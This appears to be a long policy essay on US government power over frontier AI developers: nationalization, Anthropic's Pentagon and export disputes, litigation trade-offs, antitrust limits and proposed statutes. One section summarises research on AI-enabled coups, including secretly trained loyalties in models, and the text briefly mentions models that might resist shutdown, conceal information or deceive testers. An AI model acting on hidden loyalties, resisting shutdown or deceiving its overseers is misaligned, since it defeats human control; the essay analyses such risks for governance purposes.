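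Even a lawful seizure would require payment, because the Fifth Amendment guarantees "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set the amount at market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under this rule, so the government might also have to pay for copying a lab's weights. Compensation for both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $1.9 trillion at June's prices, which is a strong practical reason to prefer contracts and licenses.

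### The case against state control

Opponents fear that state control would concentrate power and remove the competition that gave the United States its lead in AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a prominent critic of centralized control over AI. On the day of Trump's remarks, David Sacks warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system.

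Partial ownership would give the government a conflict of interest. It buys AI systems, investigates AI companies and licenses their exports, and as a shareholder it would profit when one of them did well. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this is like giving a referee a stake in the teams. If the Commerce Department owned 5% of OpenAI, any order it sent to Anthropic would look like an attempt to hurt a competitor. The Intel deal supports DeHaven's concern. After the government bought in, Lutnick called other technology leaders and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to a New York Times story that Mallaby described.

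Government-held shares also pass to the next administration, so people who trust this president with a lab's voting shares have to consider whether they would trust his successor with them. In the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, a former Federal Trade Commission official says that stakes across the AI supply chain could give leverage to a future president, particularly a Democrat who wanted to regulate the industry.

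Supporters of a national project answer that private labs don't offer much of a check on power either. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for over two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested." He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. A single project could also delay a dangerous training run without a domestic rival overtaking it. He expects companies to develop civilian uses once the dangerous period is over, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

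The Boeing comparison makes the transition sound easier than it would be. Airlines were not yet using 707s when Boeing was building bombers, but millions of people already use frontier models at work and could lose access to them. Aschenbrenner's argument about restraint is stronger, but it depends on the institutions he relies on still working when the government controls a technology that could replace many of the officials who might refuse an order.

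*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with the present system of lightly regulated private labs. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. It rates the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious users as high under private development but low under a national project, because fewer people could get dangerous models. But it rates the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high under a national project and moderate under private development. These ratings are judgments by two researchers at MIRI, who would prefer an international halt to either approach. Still, they capture the trade-off well, because secrecy would keep models from terrorists but also from people who could expose their misuse.

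### How either side could use AI to seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The study describes three ways AI might enable a coup. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly train loyalty to themselves into a model that others then rely on. Or a small group could keep the best AI capabilities for itself and use them to plan a takeover, run propaganda or break into military networks.

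Company executives and heads of state could both use AI to seize power. An executive controls the training, so he is better placed to hide a loyalty to himself in a model that the army later buys. A president already commands the army and could openly order it to adopt systems that obey him. The Pentagon's worry that nobody can list everything a model has learned to do therefore applies to a government lab as well. Forethought's researchers recommend rules that forbid models from assisting with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several groups, so that none has a monopoly. Shared access is hardest to achieve under a single national project, because the developer and the army answer to the same president.

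Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should start such a project, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

- Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff could also raise objections anonymously through a representative.
- Both staff and leaders could pause work in an emergency, and the project would have to make a case for safety before each new stage.
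- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or reject new training runs.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the people managing the dangers.
- A geopolitics division would plan for theft of the weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.
- Another team would develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The board would set limits on how much research AI systems could do by themselves.

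For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel might have carried Szilard's petition to Truman in time.

Most of these measures are better suited to preventing accidents than coups. An engineer who finds that a model has begun to deceive its testers can use the reporting system, and leaders who want the project to succeed have reason to listen. But if the leaders are the danger, the report goes to the people it should be protecting against. The board could stop them only if it had independent access to the models and the president could not simply replace its members. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, and notes that most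 of Congress did not know the Manhattan Project existed. Congress would have to settle these terms before the project began, while the labs were still private and lawmakers could refuse to fund it.

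## Whether a developer should resist, comply or cooperate

The leading American AI developers are still private companies, so their executives have to decide how to respond to a government demand. They can cooperate by helping before anyone orders them to, comply by obeying an order, or resist by refusing or challenging a demand through lawful means. The decision depends partly on money and time, which a company can at least estimate, and partly on who should control a dangerous technology.

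### Six lawful options

| Option | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early cooperation | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | No court ever checks whether the request was justified |
| Compliance with negotiation | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and got it back after 18 days | The company makes promises, and the legal question stays open |
| Compliance with a lawsuit | Anthropic challenged its exclusion by the Pentagon | Courts are slow and tend to defer |
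| Refusal to contract | Google left Project Maven | A competitor can take the work |
| Public appeal | Dario Amodei published his refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Officials may find it harder to back down |
| Joint action with competitors | Trade associations filed a brief for Anthropic | Antitrust law forbids some kinds of agreement |

A developer can combine several of these responses. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused a contract term, explained itself in public, sued, and kept talking to officials. Its call for support drew a wide range of backers. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs on its side from 149 former judges, a group of Catholic moral theologians and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, among others, but two of the three judges hearing the case ruled against it.

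Cooperating usually harms a developer least before officials have committed themselves to an order. Politico lends some support to David Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5, describing a "frantic 24-hour effort" to persuade the company to pull the model. On a call that Friday, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. He may have been right about the bypass and still have made a poor decision, because a voluntary pause over the weekend would have done the company far less harm than 18 days offline.

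But a company can address only the concerns it hears about. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. A developer in that position could offer to suspend the model for a few days if the government shares its evidence, so that both sides have time to assess the danger.

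### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

A developer facing an order can compare a lawsuit with a settlement. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *C* its legal costs, *R* the expected cost of retaliation, and *S* the value of the settlement it could get, after subtracting whatever it has to concede. It should sue if

*p* × *V* − *C* − *R* > *S*

The first example, with invented numbers, is a short shutdown. The order costs the developer $10 million a day, and officials would probably lift it after 60 days without any pressure. If the developer sued, a judge could suspend the order on day 40, which would save 20 days, or $200 million. A settlement on day 20 would save 40 days, or $400 million, but the concessions would cost $100 million.

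If a lasting exclusion would cost the developer $1 billion a year for three years, winning a lawsuit after six months would save $2.5 billion. A settlement would save the full $3 billion, but the developer would have to accept a contract term it opposes. It thinks the term would do $2.8 billion of harm, counting staff who would resign, customers who would leave and its own objection to the work.

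| | Short shutdown | Lasting exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 40% |
| Value of winning | $200 million | $2,500 million |
| Legal costs | $5 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost of retaliation | $50 million | $300 million |
| **Expected value of suing** | **$25 million** | **$680 million** |
| **Value of settling** | **$300 million** | **$200 million** |

The developer should settle the shutdown and fight the exclusion. In the shutdown, even a certain victory would be worth only $145 million after costs, so the quality of its legal arguments hardly matters. In the exclusion, it should sue if its chance of winning is above about 21%. But if it put the harm from the contract term at only $1 billion, the settlement would be worth $2 billion, and it would need a 93% chance of winning to justify suing. The result therefore depends mostly on how much harm the company assigns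 to the term, which is the hardest number to estimate honestly.

The real cases fit this pattern. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days from Anthropic's petition to its judgment, about eleven times as long as the Fable shutdown. Fixed costs also push a developer toward a quick settlement. According to an article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to roughly $113 million a day, which the company would owe even if an order took all its models offline.

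Estimating the chance of winning is difficult too. Days after the June order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's legal position "facially plausible," Understanding AI reported. An analysis in Lawfare found it "far from clear" that using a model remotely counts as an export. If the government relies on two laws and the developer has an independent 60% chance of winning each case, its chance of winning both is only 36%. Winning one may still be worthwhile, as it was for Anthropic in California, where Judge Lin struck down the ban on all commercial dealings.

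A company that sues can still settle, but the lawsuit can affect the terms it gets. Officials with a weak case may offer more to avoid a ruling, or may take offense and offer less. The rule also leaves out the effects on everyone except the company. Anthropic's settlement helped mainly Anthropic, whereas a court decision on whether access to a model is an export would help every American lab. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that the partial reopening did little to answer that question. Since the company that sues pays the costs while its competitors share the benefit, labs will probably sue less often than would be best for the industry as a whole.

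### When a competitor says yes

A refusal to sell achieves less if the government can buy the same thing elsewhere. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose four suppliers decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a demand. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the government would find a willing supplier 59% of the time. Each supplier would need an almost 95% chance of refusing for all four to refuse 80% of the time.

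The companies probably do not decide independently, because they watch each other and compete for the same staff. Some influences, such as pressure from employees, make them more likely to refuse together. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to reject government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting, according to Fortune (2026). If such pressure were strong enough to make all four companies always choose the same way, they would all refuse 80% of the time.

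Other influences make the companies less likely to refuse together. Each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies, and seeing one supplier punished may frighten the rest. If the government approached the four companies in turn, and their chances of refusing were 80%, 70%, 60% and 40%, all four would refuse only about 13% of the time. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic's talks failed, looks more like this scenario, though OpenAI said it had safeguards of its own.

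A developer that refuses alone can still disadvantage the government, because switching suppliers takes months and the replacement may be worse. In October, 17 former national-security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos as a sign of what it loses by excluding Anthropic (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). But Anthropic keeps this advantage only until another lab builds an equally capable model.

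There may also be a moral reason to refuse even when refusing would not stop the work. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a keener man will take it and work faster. Williams thought that someone who looked only at the results would overlook the importance of George himself doing the work. A company has less claim to a conscience than George, but its employees have the same claim as he does, and they would have to build the model.

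### Who should decide how the state uses AI

The America First Policy Institute based its brief supporting the Pentagon on an argument like Palmer Luckey's, that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. O'Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot sell into the defense system, present itself as indispensable, and then decide when the country may use its product.

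The concern that a supplier could limit military operations is realistic. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have had good reasons, but a military operation depended on one businessman's judgment. If every supplier sets its own limits, commanders also have to know which rules apply to each system they use. And an executive who refuses on principle could have a successor who refuses because of a business deal with another country.

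Sam Altman has made a related argument, saying that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Fortune took this as a reply to Amodei. OpenAI had just taken the work that Anthropic refused, so Altman had an interest in this view, but that doesn't make it wrong.

Those who defend a company's right to refuse can accept that elected officials command the army. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) acknowledged that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply-chain risks, but still backed Anthropic. Elected officials have the powers the law gives them, and those don't ordinarily include making a private company sell whatever they want. If voters want the state to have that power, Congress can grant it, with limits.

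Refusal can also check abuses that elections are slow to catch. In 2006 USA Today reported that after the September 11 attacks, the telephone company Qwest had declined to give the National Security Agency its customers' calling records without a court order. Bigger phone companies took part in the program. Voters could not object because the program was secret, and a federal appeals court ruled only in 2015 that the law the government relied on did not authorize bulk collection of phone records. An official who asks for "all lawful uses" may sincerely believe that a use is lawful, and the mistake may come to light only many years later. AI makes this check more important, because a model could do work that once needed many people, any of whom might have objected.

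Both sides have a good argument, but about different decisions. Officials should decide what the army does, and a company should be able to decide what it sells if it states its limits before the customer depends on the product, applies them whoever is president, and gives the customer time to leave. Anthropic did reasonably well on these conditions, since its two limits had been in its terms from the start and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. It did less well if, as Emil Michael claims, it expected officers to ask it for an exception during an attack.

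As Thayer argues, a vendor's conditions may be a risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage, but the Pentagon can deal with that risk by buying from someone else.

### Refusing to sell and defying a safety order

The argument for refusing to sell does not justify ignoring an order to withdraw a dangerous product. When a company refuses to sell, the army lacks one supplier, and the public is no less safe than before the offer. A developer that defies a safety order puts strangers at risk and makes itself the only judge of a product it earns money from. If Amazon had found a way to turn Fable 5 into a serious cyber weapon, the victims would have been hospitals and companies that had no part in Anthropic's decision.

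A developer should obey a safety order first and contest it afterward, even if it thinks the evidence is thin. Obeying a mistaken order loses the company some weeks of revenue, but defying a correct one may cause permanent damage. This reasoning weakens as the order continues. After a few weeks, officials have had time to test the model and explain what would make it safe, and if they have done neither, the developer has a much better reason to sue.

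Officials can also call an order a safety measure when it is really a punishment, so a developer should not decide whether to comply by the label alone. A useful test is what the company would have to do. Withdrawing a model or repairing its safeguards at least tends to reduce danger, while removing a safeguard tends to increase it. A developer that thinks removing a safeguard would make the model unsafe has a good reason to refuse and let a court decide.

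A Council on Foreign Relations commentary published after the June order treats it as settled that the government, not the company, will determine whether a model or a use of it is too dangerous. That is right about prohibitions, since the state can forbid a company to sell something the company considers safe, as it does with drugs. But it does not follow that the state can make a company supply something the company considers unsafe.

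### The penalty for candor

Developers know more than anyone about what their models can do, so governments depend on them to report dangers. But a company that reports dangers may give officials a reason to act against it, and Amodei's critics say this happened to Anthropic. Some technologists blamed the June order on Anthropic's repeated warnings, particularly about Mythos. In 2026, Anthropic and Amodei used words about risk, regulation or restrictions 5 times in every 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 times for OpenAI and Altman, according to a Financial Times count cited in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

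The count shows that Anthropic talked about danger more than OpenAI did, but it doesn't show that this caused the order. In a June post, Sacks instead blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. A senior official likewise told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). OpenAI's experience is also evidence against the critics' theory, since the company publicly rated Astra as Critical for cyber risk and received no export order. Still, Anthropic's warnings probably made officials more willing to believe that a jailbreak of its model was an emergency.

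In the Pentagon case, the use of Anthropic's words is easier to document. Foretek (2026) reported on November 10 that the America First Policy Institute had urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world. The institute has a fair point, because a company that says its product could endanger humanity can't expect the government to treat it like a maker of ordinary software.

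But the warnings concern frontier AI in general, including the models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon, so they support rules for every developer much better than they support excluding one. The judges' doubts at the hearing in May also apply to every developer's models, as any honest developer would admit. Bloomberg Government reported that Judge Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and that Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box."

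The public would be worse off if developers kept quiet about incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosures, outsiders would know little about how its agents reached Hugging Face, and Services Australia might never have learned of the breach of its Medicare portal. If labs conclude that they will be punished for disclosing incidents, they will stop, and officials will learn about dangerous models from the people those models harm. The 17 former officials made a similar argument about safeguards, writing that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation."

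Staying silent about risks may also be illegal. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information," according to Common Dreams, which cited a Reuters report. The Common Dreams article used these warnings to argue that Congress should delay the share sale until a licensing system was in place.

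A developer can reduce the penalty without hiding anything by reporting specific findings instead of making general statements about catastrophe. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by calling them frightening. General statements help officials very little and are easy to quote in a brief. A specific finding, such as how often a model completed a simulated attack and which safeguards stopped it, is more useful to a regulator and harder to misuse. Governments can help by promising milder treatment to companies that report promptly, as Australia is considering.

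### What competitors may do together

If all the leading labs refused the same demands, the government could not replace one with another. The labs also have a financial reason to defend each other. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models, which export orders could prevent.

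Anthropic has often been alone. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that by late July the company was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign an open letter to Washington led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Its positions had strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners. Other companies are less likely to risk their own contracts for a competitor that will not join their campaigns.

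Amodei tried to change this in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that labs must improve their models more slowly, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic had suggested in June that a slowdown might help, but only if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. In the essay, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

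The companies could adopt outside evaluators quickly because each could do so alone, at modest cost, and benefit from the publicity. Slowing down is harder because a lab that slows while others continue loses customers and staff, so each needs to know that the others will keep their word. None of these proposals would have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon, because they concern how fast labs build models, not what governments may do with those models.

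American antitrust law lets competitors petition the government together, even when they hope to gain commercially. The Supreme Court has protected this since *Noerr* in 1961, so joint briefs and public letters to Congress are fairly safe. Companies can also usually write a technical standard together, such as the planned scale for rating jailbreaks, if they do not use it to fix prices or shut out a competitor.

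An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because the Sherman Act of 1890 was meant to stop companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

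A joint refusal to supply the Pentagon could also be illegal. In 1983 lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an unlawful boycott, although it accepted that better pay might have improved the defense of the poor. AI labs could argue that their case is different because they would be refusing a use of their product, not demanding more money. They would still be taking a considerable risk, because each lab also has a commercial interest in the terms of government contracts.

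Each company can lawfully announce its own limits and keep to them, even if its competitors then do the same, as long as they have not agreed to do so. To coordinate further, companies need help from the government. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. That could cover an agreement to delay dangerous training runs, but it would not help companies jointly refuse the president's own demands.

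### Discretionary orders and rules fixed in advance

These decisions are difficult in large part because developers don't know what the government will do next. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary argues that, because no comprehensive federal law covers AI, officials can regulate developers only through "ad hoc legal contortions" with export controls and supply-chain designations. Hoefer adds that each such order becomes a precedent, and that the orders together can form a system of rules before anyone has decided to create one. The EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the same administration had cut back rules against serious dangers, including AI attacks on government systems.

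A statute can state in advance what triggers an order, what evidence officials need, and how a company can answer. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a company to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard, and the EU's courts can review the fine. These powers are broader than anything in Lutnick's letter, but a developer can read them before it releases a model. The act does not apply to AI used only for military, defense or national-security purposes, so it would not have helped with a dispute like the Pentagon's.

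American states have also moved toward written rules, with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. This would make disclosure a routine duty, so a company that admitted a problem would attract less suspicion. But a state law cannot stop federal officials from using their export or procurement powers.

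*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a national system could develop in stages. A developer would notify the government before a training run that used more than a set amount of computing, and later would also have to submit a risk assessment. Independent testers would examine the finished model. Eventually a regulator could decide whether to allow its release, and could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training if the results were poor. Officials would then raise objections before millions of people relied on the model. Belfield admits that computing is only a stand-in for danger, chosen because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. The threshold would also miss a small model with unusual capabilities, or a jailbreak discovered after release.

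Officials would therefore still need emergency powers. A statute could let them suspend a model at once but make the order expire after, say, two weeks unless they gave the developer their evidence and persuaded a judge to extend it. The Supreme Court imposed similar conditions on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*. A judge might find it hard to assess a jailbreak in that time, but an independent testing office could advise the court.

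Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* likewise argues that Congress should set a framework based on transparency and evidence. But written procedures are not enough by themselves. FASCSA contained several, and the D.C. Circuit treated Hegseth's failure to follow some of them as harmless. A new law would protect developers better if it voided any order made without the required steps.

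A licensing system could give the government another way to pressure a company. The Common Dreams article proposes a federal license for every frontier developer, but warns that no administration should be able to use it to extract favors, "including unrestricted military access to AI models." To prevent that, Congress would have to keep the office that approves models separate from the departments that buy them, and allow that office to refuse a license only for safety reasons.
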